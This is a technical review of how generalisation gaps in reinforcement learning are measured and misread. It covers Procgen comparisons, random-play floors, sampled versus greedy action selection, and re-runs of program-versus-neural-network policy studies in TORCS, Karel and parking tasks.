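Compared with PPO, IDAAC improved both scores, so better training may explain part of its test gain. Compared with PPG, it scored 12 points lower in training and about 12 higher on the test. Better training cannot explain that. (The training and test columns have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other would not give a gap.)

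Much of IDAAC's lead on the test comes from two games, BigFish and Plunder, in which PPO scored so poorly that improvements look very large as percentages. Recalculating simple averages from the scores for the other 14 games puts IDAAC and PPG nearly level on the test, at about 134% and 131%, but PPG still leads in training by about 134% to 114%. The evidence that IDAAC gets more test performance out of a given training score is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is the better method overall.

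In five individual games, PPG and IDAAC also had training scores within 0.2 points of each other, and IDAAC scored higher on the test in all five. The difference was small in Ninja (6.8 against 6.6) and Jumper (6.3 against 5.9), larger in CoinRun (9.4 against 8.9) and Miner (9.5 against 7.4), and largest in Climber (8.3 against 2.8). The Climber result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because PPG's 2.8 is half of plain PPO's score and is identical, including the spread between runs, to PPG's entry for Heist.

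### When a smaller gap means better generalisation

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) tested a different change to PPO on the same games. Its method, CLOP, randomly swaps neighbouring cells in the network's internal map of the image during training, which discourages the policy from depending on exact positions. The paper reports that CLOP reduced the gap by 30% on average. Its scores for individual games show that the gap shrank for different reasons in different games.

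| Game | PPO: training, test | With CLOP: training, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.7, 8.4 | 12.8, 9.8 | 4.3 to 3.0 |
| Climber | 10.2, 6.3 | 9.6, 7.4 | 3.9 to 2.2 |
| Leaper | 7.1, 6.5 | 9.9, 9.2 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Ninja | 9.6, 6.5 | 8.0, 5.8 | 3.1 to 2.2 |

The Miner result is close to ideal evidence for better generalisation, since the training scores are almost equal and the test score rose by 1.4. In Climber, the test score rose even though the training score fell. In Leaper, CLOP greatly improved performance on new levels, but the training score rose slightly more, so the gap grew. In Ninja, CLOP made the policy worse on both sets of levels, and the gap shrank only because the training score fell further. The same happened in CaveFlyer and Plunder. Bertoin and Rachelson suspect that training had not converged in these three games.

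Bertoin and Rachelson also calculated each method's gap as a percentage of its training score. In Heist, IDAAC's score fell 22%, from 4.5 in training to 3.5 on new levels, while CLOP's fell 52%, from 9.3 to 4.5. IDAAC was much more robust by this measure, yet CLOP scored higher on new levels, where IDAAC was barely above random play. They warn readers to consider absolute test performance as well, because "a small generalization gap alone is not sufficient to characterize a method".

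Their table of relative drops has another problem. They measured PPO and CLOP themselves but took the rival methods' training scores from earlier papers, and some of the resulting figures are implausible. In Leaper, for example, a method called IBAC-SNI has a test score of 6.8, two and a half times its training score of 2.7. The results of Raileanu and Fergus include a similar oddity in StarPilot, where PLR, a method that concentrates on levels where its value estimates are poor, scores 2.6 in training and 27.9 on the test. That training figure may come from the episodes PLR selected for training, which could be unusually hard. It is safer to test the finished policy in the same way on the training and test levels, as Cobbe and colleagues did for CoinRun with 10,000 episodes per score.

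Comparing the two papers shows how much depends on the baseline. Both used PPO, trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels with an IMPALA network and settings recommended by Procgen's designers, but they used different code.

| Game | PPO in Raileanu and Fergus: training, test | PPO in Bertoin and Rachelson: training, test | IDAAC: training, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 29.0, 24.9 | 44.7, 36.1 | 38.6, 37.0 |
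| Chaser | 4.1, 3.5 | 8.0, 6.9 | 7.5, 6.8 |
| Climber | 6.9, 5.6 | 10.2, 6.3 | 10.2, 8.3 |
| BigFish | 9.2, 3.7 | 18.1, 4.3 | 21.8, 18.5 |

In StarPilot and Chaser, IDAAC clearly beat the original PPO policies, but the better-trained PPO policies roughly matched it on the test, so its original lead there could have come largely from better training. In Climber, the better-trained PPO had the same training score as IDAAC but still did 2 points worse on new levels. In BigFish, PPO's training score nearly doubled between the two papers, but its test score rose by only 0.6, leaving it 14 points behind IDAAC. Because of the difference in code, this is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that IDAAC's advantage came partly from trainability in some games and mostly from generalisation in others.

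### Choosing and generating training levels

Researchers can also change how often a policy practises each level. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several sampling rules using an upper limit on the gap from earlier work:

$$G \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(L;\pi)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, and returns lie between −D/2 and D/2. I(L; π) is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, which measures how much the policy's behaviour depends on which level it is playing. A policy that recognises each level and plays a memorised solution has higher mutual information, and therefore a larger maximum gap, than one that plays by general rules.

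Garcin and colleagues estimated this mutual information by training a simple classifier to guess which of 200 Procgen levels a policy was playing from the network's internal response to a single image. The classifier was right 49% of the time when the policy had practised all levels equally often. Its accuracy fell to 34% for policies that practised more on levels where their value estimates were poor, and to 23% for policies whose levels were chosen by a rule designed to minimise the mutual information directly.

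The last rule produced the smallest gap, but the harm to training outweighed that benefit. This is consistent with the formula, which limits the difference between the two scores but not how low either can be. The rule based on value estimates worked better. It improved the training score slightly and the test score considerably more, so the researchers concluded that faster learning was not the main reason for its success.

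Garcin and colleagues' second set of experiments used a maze game in which moss tends to be near the goal and lava far from it. The policy sees only its immediate surroundings, so it does well to follow the moss and avoid the lava. The researchers compared policies trained on 512 example levels with this pattern against policies from methods that generate their own training levels, either by placing objects at random or by editing levels the policy had not yet mastered.

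The policies trained on generated levels had small gaps between their scores on the 512 examples and on held-out levels of the same type, but only because they did badly on both. Many of the generated levels lacked the useful relationship between moss, lava and goal. Except for the policies trained on purely random levels, they tended to do much better on the levels they had practised, so they had trained successfully for a different task.

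The gap here is small if the 512 examples count as the training set, but it can be large if the training set is the generated levels on which the policies actually trained. Garcin and colleagues propose reporting the difference between a policy's scores on its generated levels and on the original examples, which they call the over-generalisation gap. Their generator, which imitates the 512 examples more closely, kept this difference low. Policies trained with it achieved 1.25 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels, although the comparison used only three training runs per method.

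### Copying a finished policy into a new network

A fresh network trained to copy a policy may also generalise better than the original. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues tested this in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) because they suspected that learning value estimates pushes networks towards memorisation. In temporal-difference learning, a network estimates the value of one state partly from its own estimate for the next. Early in training, these estimates are crude and can differ sharply between similar states. The paper's analysis suggests that fitting them teaches the network to treat each state separately, and that it continues to do so after the estimates improve.

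A new network that learns only from the finished policy never sees those early targets. Lyle and colleagues took PPO policies that had trained on just ten levels of each Procgen game and used them as teachers. A newly initialised student then learned to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities on stored observations by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{student}}(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\right) + \lambda H(\pi_{\text{student}})\right]$$

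The first term measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's. The second measures how random the student's choices are, and λ sets its weight. This process, called distillation, gives the student no additional levels to learn from. Yet the students scored significantly higher than their teachers on new levels of BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight.

Better training is an unlikely explanation, since the student was only imitating the teacher on the teacher's own data. But Lyle and colleagues plot both scores for the teachers and only the test score for the students, so their plots don't rule it out. A student can occasionally outperform its teacher even on familiar levels, for example by smoothing over inconsistent choices. In a related experiment, students that copied the teacher's actions matched or nearly matched its performance in three of four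 Atari games, which suggests that large training gains are not typical.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Lyle and colleagues credit both the absence of temporal-difference learning and the student's fixed targets. But the student also starts from a fresh network, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these three differences.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that has trained for a long time may learn new tasks less well than a fresh one, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, distinguish it from forgetting, because a network may retain its old skills and still become progressively worse at learning new ones. They note that the problem is especially hard to study in reinforcement learning, where a policy's behaviour determines its training data. A policy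 may stop improving because its network can no longer learn or because it no longer reaches informative situations.

In this field, trainability is the ability to keep fitting new training data after earlier training, and generalisability is the ability to perform well on unseen data after the same training. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) explain that the difference matters because plasticity loss and overfitting affect the two scores differently. Researchers usually measure plasticity by training performance, so restoring it should improve both scores. With overfitting, further gains in training performance come at the expense of performance on new data.

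Juliani and Ash trained PPO policies over ten rounds, mainly in a small grid world where the policy collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Between rounds, they scrambled the policy's view of the grid, replaced the old levels with 100 new ones, or added 100 new levels to the old ones. They compared policies that kept their network from round to round with policies that started each round with a fresh one.

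When the set of levels kept growing, policies that kept their network did better on the training levels because of their earlier training, but did worse than fresh networks on unseen levels. A comparison based only on training performance would have favoured keeping the old network.

Layer normalisation, a common technique that keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, restored training performance, but its effect on unseen levels was inconsistent. When the researchers scrambled the view, policies with layer normalisation did worse on unseen levels than policies with no remedy. Combining it with a technique that continually pulls the network's weights back towards their starting values, or towards fresh random ones, solved the problems in both training and unseen levels.

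These results are harder to interpret because Juliani and Ash report scores relative to the end of the first round, and layer normalisation tends to improve performance even when the tasks do not change. A policy that starts from a higher score can drop further, so a larger decline does not necessarily mean a lower final score. Absolute scores for both sets of levels would resolve the ambiguity.

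They also looked for features of the network that predicted its performance. In a statistical model with five such features, the sizes of the weights and gradients predicted training performance. Only the number of dead units (parts of the network that no longer respond to any input) predicted test performance. These are correlations, but they suggest that a remedy chosen for its effect on training may not address what limits performance on new levels.

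Lillo and Cheney's image-recognition results show that networks with similar scores under ordinary training can differ in how well they learn later. They compared eleven activation functions, the formulas that determine how each unit in a network responds to its input, using the same network and training budget. When the network trained on all the images together, nine of the eleven reached between 71% and 74% accuracy. When the classes arrived in stages, the same nine ranged from 21% to 33%. GELU and Leaky ReLU scored 72.5% and 72.0% in ordinary training but 20.9% and 28.6% in stages. Some of that difference may come from forgetting earlier classes, which also lowers accuracy in the staged test.

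## Calibrating scores against random play

A score of 3 on new levels may reflect some transferred skill or none, depending on what random play scores on the same levels. Keshari measured random play in eight Procgen games in the September 2026 study that produced the Heist results described earlier. For each game, Keshari trained three PPO policies with the standard IMPALA network and three with a variant called FPN (feature pyramid network), which combines image features from several scales. Each policy trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. For StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist, Keshari also trained policies for 25 million steps, with three to nine runs per network.

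Each finished policy then played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on a set of 100 held-out levels, in three batches. Procgen normally picks the levels for a batch at random, so two tests of the same policy may use different levels. Keshari fixed these draws in advance and measured the random floor on the same draws. The training and held-out levels therefore have separate floors, and an unusually easy batch should raise both the floor and the policy's score.

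### Similar gaps with different meanings

The Heist scores after 25 million steps, 6.94 in training and 3.00 on held-out levels, give a raw retained fraction of 0.43, which suggests that nearly half of what the policies learned carried over. But random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 on the same levels, so the floor-adjusted fraction is

$$\frac{3.00 - 3.15}{6.94 - 3.54} = \frac{-0.15}{3.40} \approx -0.04$$

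The policies completed 69% of their training levels, about twice as many as random play. On new levels, they completed 30% and random play completed 32%, so there was no measurable transfer. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out difference runs from −0.73 to 0.44. Dividing both ends by 3.40 gives a range of roughly −0.21 to 0.13 for the adjusted fraction, so a little transfer is possible, but far less than 43%.

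The table gives the same calculation for other games, averaged over both networks, with the random floor in brackets.

| Game, training steps | Training score | Held-out score | Retained fraction | Floor-adjusted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist, 8 million | 4.42 (3.54) | 2.88 (3.15) | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| Heist, 25 million | 6.94 (3.54) | 3.00 (3.15) | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Miner, 8 million | 7.48 (1.24) | 5.93 (1.17) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
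| StarPilot, 8 million | 18.12 (1.40) | 18.35 (1.67) | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| StarPilot, 25 million | 29.98 (1.40) | 27.87 (1.67) | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| FruitBot, 8 million | 24.10 (−2.43) | 22.89 (−2.66) | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| FruitBot, 25 million | 26.88 (−2.43) | 20.96 (−2.66) | 0.78 | 0.81 |

At 8 million steps, Heist and Miner have almost the same gap, 1.54 and 1.55. The Miner policies nevertheless scored five times the floor on new levels, while the Heist policies did no better than chance. (The −0.31 for Heist is unreliable, because the training score was not significantly above its own floor either.)

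The gap grew in all three games with longer runs, but for different reasons. In StarPilot, it went from −0.23, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 2.11, but the held-out score also rose by more than 9 points. The policies improved a lot on new levels and slightly more on familiar ones. In FruitBot, the training score rose by about 3 points while the held-out score fell by about 2, which looks like ordinary overfitting. In Heist, only the training score changed.

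Training length may not be the only cause of these changes. With 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, each update to the network used far more data, and the number of updates fell from about 1,950 to 380.

Heist is a hard game to generalise in, and Keshari's policies were not unusual in failing. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, note that methods had barely improved on a random walk in Heist and Maze until ExpGen. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, based ExpGen on the idea that exploring a level is harder to memorise than solving it. The method trains ten policies to collect reward and another to visit as many different situations as possible. During a test, it follows the ten if enough of them agree on an action, and otherwise explores for a few steps. An earlier method, LEEP, also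 trains several policies but in effect acts at random when they disagree.

The next table gives Heist scores from the ExpGen paper, all after training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The adjusted fractions use Keshari's floors, so they are approximate.

| Method | Training score | Held-out score | Retained fraction | Floor-adjusted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
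| PPG | 7.4 | 2.8 | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| IDAAC | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| LEEP | 7.1 | 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| ExpGen | 9.4 | 7.4 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

IDAAC and ExpGen retain the same raw fraction of their training scores on new levels, although ExpGen completed 74% of those levels and IDAAC only 35%, which is close to chance. Subtracting the random-play score separates them, but IDAAC's adjusted fraction is very uncertain because its training score is only about 1 point above random play. LEEP and PPG have nearly equal training scores. PPG's is slightly higher, yet LEEP scored 1.7 points more on new levels, so better training can't explain LEEP's advantage in this game.

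### Sampling an action or taking the likeliest

A PPO policy gives each action a probability. In a test, researchers can either sample actions according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one (greedy selection). The two rules produce nearly the same behaviour if the policy puts almost all its probability on one action. Otherwise, they turn the same network into two different policies.

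Keshari tested every policy both ways. These are held-out scores after 8 million steps:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In all six Miner runs, sampling scored well above chance and greedy selection scored below it. In FruitBot, greedy selection scored higher than sampling in every run, so no fixed correction can convert between sampled and greedy scores.

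The choice also affects the gap. In Miner the gap shrinks from 1.55 to 0.61 under greedy selection, but this isn't evidence of better generalisation, because the greedy training score is only 1.21, about the same as random play. In Heist after 25 million steps, greedy selection scored 3.55 on the training levels against a floor of 3.54. Under sampling, the same policies completed more than two thirds of those levels, so a researcher who tested only with greedy selection might wrongly conclude that they had learned nothing.

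A greedy policy may do worse than chance because it gets stuck. If the wrong move has a slightly higher probability than the others in some position, the policy will make that move every time it returns there, whereas a random policy eventually leaves that position and may reach the goal. Another possible cause is specific to Procgen, where several of the 15 actions often do the same thing. Suppose a policy gives three equivalent "left" actions 15% each and a single "right" action 20%. Greedy selection goes right, even though the total probability of going left is 45%.

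Keshari checked the second explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions and then picking the largest total. This changed the kind of move on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores did not improve, so getting stuck is the more likely cause. The check is imperfect, as it also lowered the average score in StarPilot from 17.89 to 14.70, possibly because some actions that looked equivalent during random play have different effects in the situations a trained policy reaches.

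Measuring the floor takes only minutes, but the policy's entropy is even easier to get because many training programs already log it. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and a high value may mean that the policy has not settled on what to do. Keshari set a threshold of 2.0 (the maximum for 15 actions is 2.71), and policies in six of the eight games exceeded it. Yet in four of those six games, the sampled policies were clearly better than random on new levels. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from probability spread over actions with identical effects. High entropy is therefore a reason to measure the floor, but it cannot replace that measurement.

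### Comparing the two networks

In Heist after 25 million steps, the IMPALA network's gap was 4.47 and FPN's was 3.41. The difference is highly significant (p = 0.0006), but Keshari calls it "a real measurement and weak evidence about generalization". The held-out scores were about 2.7 for IMPALA and 3.3 for FPN, and neither is distinguishable from the floor of 3.15. About a third of the difference in gaps comes from IMPALA's higher training score, and the rest from FPN's slightly higher held-out score. For the same policies, the p-value for the held-out difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the batch of levels.

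In StarPilot, both networks scored far above random play. IMPALA had a larger generalisation gap than FPN only because it scored higher in training (31.0 against 28.9). Their scores on held-out levels did not detectably differ (p = 0.90), so the larger gap is no reason to avoid IMPALA.

BossFight, which had only the 8-million-step runs, is a real case where subtracting the random-play floor reverses the order. IMPALA barely learned the game, scoring 0.42 in training and 0.37 on new levels, while FPN scored 2.98 and 2.35. IMPALA has the smaller gap and the higher retained fraction, 0.88 to FPN's 0.79. After subtracting the floors, 0.01 for training levels and 0.09 for new ones, FPN leads by 0.76 to 0.68. Three runs per network are too few to trust that narrow lead, especially with IMPALA's scores so close to zero, but IMPALA no longer appears more robust, and FPN scored about six times as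 much on the new levels.

### What twelve codebases do

Keshari read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including PLR and DAAC, to see how they test policies. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions from their PPO-style policies. The twelfth, PPG, trains on the full range of levels. Published Procgen gaps therefore mostly describe sampled policies, and results from a new study that used greedy selection would not be comparable with them.

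Only two of the eleven set the rule deliberately. In the other nine, the test code does not set it explicitly, and the policy samples by default or because the test reuses the training code. A small code change could switch the rule without anyone noticing.

Six of the eleven also report a running average of test episodes played during training, which mixes the scores of several versions of the policy. They calculate the training score the same way, so the two are at least consistent. Keshari did not measure how much these averages differ from the finished policy's test score, and does not claim that any published result is wrong.

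### Fixed constants and measured floors

Researchers have long used random play as a reference, but usually to put games with different reward scales on a common one. Cobbe and colleagues normalise Procgen scores with two constants per game:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here R is the policy's average return, and the upper constant is the highest achievable score or an estimate of it. The 2020 Procgen competition used the same formula, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

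This doesn't calibrate the gap, because the lower constant is the same for both scores and cancels out:

$$S_{\text{norm}} - T_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S - T}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Dividing one normalised score by the other gives a fraction adjusted for a fixed floor, (T − R_min) / (S − R_min). For Heist, where R_min is 3.5, this fraction is −0.15 after 25 million steps, which supports the same conclusion as the measured floors. But a single constant can't account for test levels that are easier or harder than the training levels. In a harsher out-of-distribution test, the training and test floors could be far apart.

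Cobbe and colleagues obtained the lower constant by training a policy whose view of the game they had blanked out, so it is not the score of random play. Such a policy can still learn a useful habit, presumably to keep running right and jumping in CoinRun. It scores 5 there, while random play scores about 3. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) uses the same constants but describes the lower one as a random agent's score. On the scale these constants set, random play in CoinRun would score about −0.3.

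The blind policy is the stricter reference, and some of Keshari's policies score below it. In Dodgeball, they scored 1.09 on new levels, significantly above the random floor of 0.47 but below the blind policy's 1.5. They had learned something that worked on new levels, but it may not have depended on what was on the screen. A study could report both references, or use the best policy that always repeats one action, which needs no training. *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the 2012 paper that introduced the standard set of Atari games, included such policies among its baselines, as described in its section on score normalisation.

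On Cobbe and colleagues' scale, where 1 is roughly perfect play, Keshari's 8-million-step policies average only 0.19 on held-out levels. This may be partly because Keshari's training code left out the usual rescaling of rewards. The findings apply most directly to studies with small training budgets, although the Heist result persisted at 25 million steps. They also come from one learning algorithm and half of the Procgen games. Most games had six runs, too few to settle whether the BigFish and BossFight policies were better than random on new levels, even though their averages were well above the floor.

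Atari researchers commonly set random play at 0 and a human player at 100. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) measured the random score from the same starting positions as the trained policies. Other papers reuse published scores, such as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which takes its random and human scores for 26 games from a 2015 paper. Reusing scores is convenient but assumes that the test conditions have not changed. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that a policy can score 21 points in a full game of Pong but not if it starts partway through.

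The assumption is weakest when researchers alter the games to test generalisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) applies the original human scores to its altered Atari games, assuming the changes barely affect difficulty, but acknowledges that testing people on the altered versions would be better. Finding human players for every variant is expensive, whereas random play is easy to measure. *Co-Design Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which methods design a robot's body along with its policy, measures random play with the same code that tests the trained policies. However, its random policy controls only the original body, so the random score for a redesigned body could be different.

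## Published comparisons run again: programs against neural networks

A policy can be a short program instead of a neural network, with conditions and loops that a person can read. Several influential studies between 2018 and 2021 found that programs generalise better than neural networks to new tasks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues re-ran three of these comparisons in a 2025 workshop paper, which they later revised as *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026). They found that neural networks could often do as well after fairly simple changes to their training. But how well the networks did depends on whether one counts the runs in which they never learned the training task.

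### The original results

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a program that controls the accelerator of a car in the racing simulator TORCS. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
if -0.011 < TrackPos < 0.011
then PID(RPM, target 0.45, weights 3.54, 0.03, 53.39)
else PID(RPM, target 0.39, weights 3.54, 0.03, 53.39)
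```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line of the track, and RPM is its engine speed. A PID controller is a standard engineering tool for moving a measurement towards a target. It responds to the current error, the accumulated recent error and the rate at which the error is changing, and the three weights set the strength of each response. The program aims for a higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and a lower one otherwise. A learning algorithm found the numbers, but people chose PID controllers as the building blocks.

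In an earlier study, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used programs of much the same form. They first trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a program that imitated it. The table gives lap times for the network and the program on their training tracks and on tracks not used in training.

| Track | Neural driver | Program |
|---|---|---|
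| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 54 s | 62 s |
| CG track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 101 s |
| E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 112 s |
| Aalborg (training) | 110 s | 159 s |
| Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 197 s |
| Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 200 s |

The neural driver was faster on both training tracks and failed on all four new ones, so better training can't explain the program's success. But "crashed" covers a wide range of performance. On Ruudskogen, the neural driver came within about 42 metres of finishing a 3,274-metre lap.

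The 2019 study was larger, with five tracks and 25 training runs per method on each. Verma and colleagues counted a crash as an infinite lap time and reported the median, so a method passed a track only if at least half of its runs finished. Training on one track and testing on another gives 20 tests across the five tracks. The programs passed 10 of them and the neural drivers passed 2.

Some of that difference comes from training. 68% of the neural drivers trained on Ruudskogen and 92% of those trained on Alpine 2 crashed on their own training track, so their failures elsewhere are weak evidence about generalisation. Without those two training tracks, the programs' lead shrinks to 5 passes out of 12, against 2 for the neural drivers. The programs also had an advantage because their training began from a simple hand-written controller that could already finish all five tracks, though very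 slowly. When Verma and colleagues started from trained neural drivers instead, the resulting programs failed on several tracks.

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested programs in Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves around walls and picks up or puts down markers. Their method, LEAPS, first learns from tens of thousands of random programs to represent each program as a point in a space where programs that behave similarly are close together. It then searches that space for the program that earns the most reward on a given task. On two tasks, programs that LEAPS found on 8×8 or 12×12 grids scored a perfect 1.00 on 100×100 grids, while neural networks scored at most 0.04.

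The third comparison concerned a car leaving a tight parking space. In 2020, Inala and colleagues used state machines as policies for this task. A state machine is a program that switches between a few simple modes of behaviour, such as driving forwards and reversing. They reported that these policies did better than neural ones when the spaces were tighter than in training.

### A racing reward with less emphasis on speed

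Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the neural drivers in TORCS crashed because they had learned to drive too fast. A driver that never needs to slow down on its training track may fail at the first sharp bend elsewhere. They tested this by changing one number, β, in the reward for each time step:

$$r = \beta V_x\cos\theta - |V_x\sin\theta| - V_x|d|$$

Here $V_x$ is the car's forward speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, the second penalises movement across it, and the third penalises driving away from the centre. The original neural drivers were trained with β = 1, and the new ones with β = 0.5.

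For a car moving forwards, the formula is the same as

$$r = V_x\left(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\right)$$

Going faster therefore increases the reward only if the expression in brackets is positive. TORCS measures d so that the edges of the track are at −1 and 1. If the car points straight along the track, extra speed increases the reward anywhere on the track with β = 1, but only in the middle half with the new reward's β = 0.5. If the car is on the centre line, extra speed increases the reward at angles below 45 degrees with β = 1 and below about 27 degrees with β = 0.5.

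The new drivers were slower on their training tracks, as intended, and many of them finished the new tracks. However, most runs never learned to complete a lap of the training track, and Rajabpour and colleagues tested only the ones that did. For drivers trained on G-Track-1, the easier training track, they reported success rates of 76% and 69%, which correspond to 10 and 9 of 13 drivers. The last column of the table counts every run, treating those that failed in training as failures on the new tracks too.

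| Training track | Runs that learned it | New track | Finished, of those that learned | Finished, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 13 of 30 | G-Track-2 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| | | E-Road | 9 of 13 (69%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Aalborg | 4 of 15 | Alpine 2 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| | | Ruudskogen | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |

The first percentage describes neural networks that have learned to drive one track, and the second describes what the training method normally produces. The cautious neural drivers did well on the first measure, although four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. About two thirds or more of the attempts counted in the second measure produced nothing usable.

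The programs finished the new tracks in all three of their runs, which is probably fairer to compare with 10 out of 13 than with 33%. This method builds each program by imitating a neural driver, so it probably needs a driver that has already learned the track. In the 2019 results, programs built this way crashed exactly as often as the neural drivers on every training track, which suggests that a program copied from a failed driver usually fails too. If the true success rate were 10 in 13, three runs would all succeed 46% of the time, so we can't conclude from these figures that the programs were more reliable.

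The cautious reward may also have made learning harder. In the 2019 study, 60% of neural drivers trained with the usual reward could finish Aalborg after 600 episodes. Only 27% of those trained with the cautious reward learned it in the same number of episodes, although other differences between the two studies could explain the gap.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would also fail on new tracks if a better search made them faster on the training track. They did not test this, and the 2019 results are mixed. Programs trained on Aalborg lapped it in a median of 147 seconds, compared with 159 for the 2018 program, and most of them crashed on Alpine 2, which the slower program had completed. But the decision trees that Verma and colleagues also trained were as fast as the neural drivers on G-Track (78 against 79 seconds) and generally did better on new tracks. Speed is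 therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the trees had the same hand-written starting point as the other programs.

### Larger grids in Karel

Trivedi and colleagues compared LEAPS with two main kinds of neural network. A convolutional network saw the entire grid. A recurrent network, which has a memory, received the same five yes-or-no readings as the programs, such as whether the cell in front was clear. Rajabpour and colleagues added a simpler network with no memory of its own, which received the same five readings plus its last action. The table combines the old and new scores on the two tasks for which the original paper emphasised generalisation.

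| Policy | StairClimber: small grid, 100×100 | Maze: small grid, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Convolutional network | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Recurrent network | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 |
| Simple network with last action | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The convolutional network's zeros on the 100×100 grids reflect a failure of training, not of generalisation. The network could not accept a larger grid as input, so Trivedi and colleagues trained a new one from scratch on those grids, and it failed to learn. The recurrent network's zero on StairClimber is not much more informative about generalisation, because that network had barely learned the small version.

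That leaves Maze, where the recurrent network did fail to generalise, scoring 1.00 on the small training grids and 0.04 on large ones. LEAPS and the simple network scored 1.00 on both, so they generalised better. The simple network is also neural, so the recurrent network's failure can't be attributed to neural networks in general.

The last action helps because the five readings are sometimes ambiguous. On a staircase, a robot going up and a robot going down can have identical readings but need different next actions. The last action can distinguish the two cases. A program's structure helps in a similar way, because what the program does next depends on which line it has reached. If a loop contains the steps for climbing one stair, their order determines which step comes next, so it does not have to be inferred from the readings.

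The choice of readings also affects how well a policy generalises. A policy that sees only nearby cells can escape a maze of any size by keeping to the wall on its right, but one that sees the whole grid can learn habits that depend on the size or layout of the training mazes.

In FourCorner, the robot has to collect a marker from each corner. The recurrent network scored 0.36 on small grids and 0.37 on large ones, while the simple network scored 1.00 on both. Neither network's score fell on the large grids, so the simple network's advantage in this task is that it trained better.

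TopOff and Harvester differ in what the robot must do on a larger grid. In TopOff, the robot adds a marker wherever it finds one. A short loop of moving forwards and checking for a marker is enough on a grid of any width, and several versions of the simple network kept a perfect score. In Harvester, the robot has to collect a marker from every cell. Harvester was the only one of the five re-run tasks that the simple network did not fully solve on the large grid.

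Harvester was a flawed test, though. Collecting each marker takes at least one action to reach the cell and another to pick the marker up, so a 100×100 grid requires nearly 20,000 actions. The test ended after 10,000, when even a perfect policy would have left about half the markers on the grid. The limit of 200 actions was enough on the 8×8 training grids. A drop in score on this task therefore reflects the action limit as well as any failure to generalise.

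The simple network also had more favourable training conditions. Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings before choosing one for the final 30 runs, and they trained on every combination of starting and goal positions where practical. They took the scores for LEAPS and the other networks from the original paper, which used five runs per method. The results show that a neural network can generalise on these tasks, but not how easy it would be to find one without knowing what to look for.

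### Parking in tighter spaces

In the parking task, the two parked cars were 12 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11 to 12 units apart in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks, and tested each on 100 starting positions from each range. The neural networks learned with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate.

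| | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in training | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Average success in the test | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Retained fraction | 0.62 | 0.21 |
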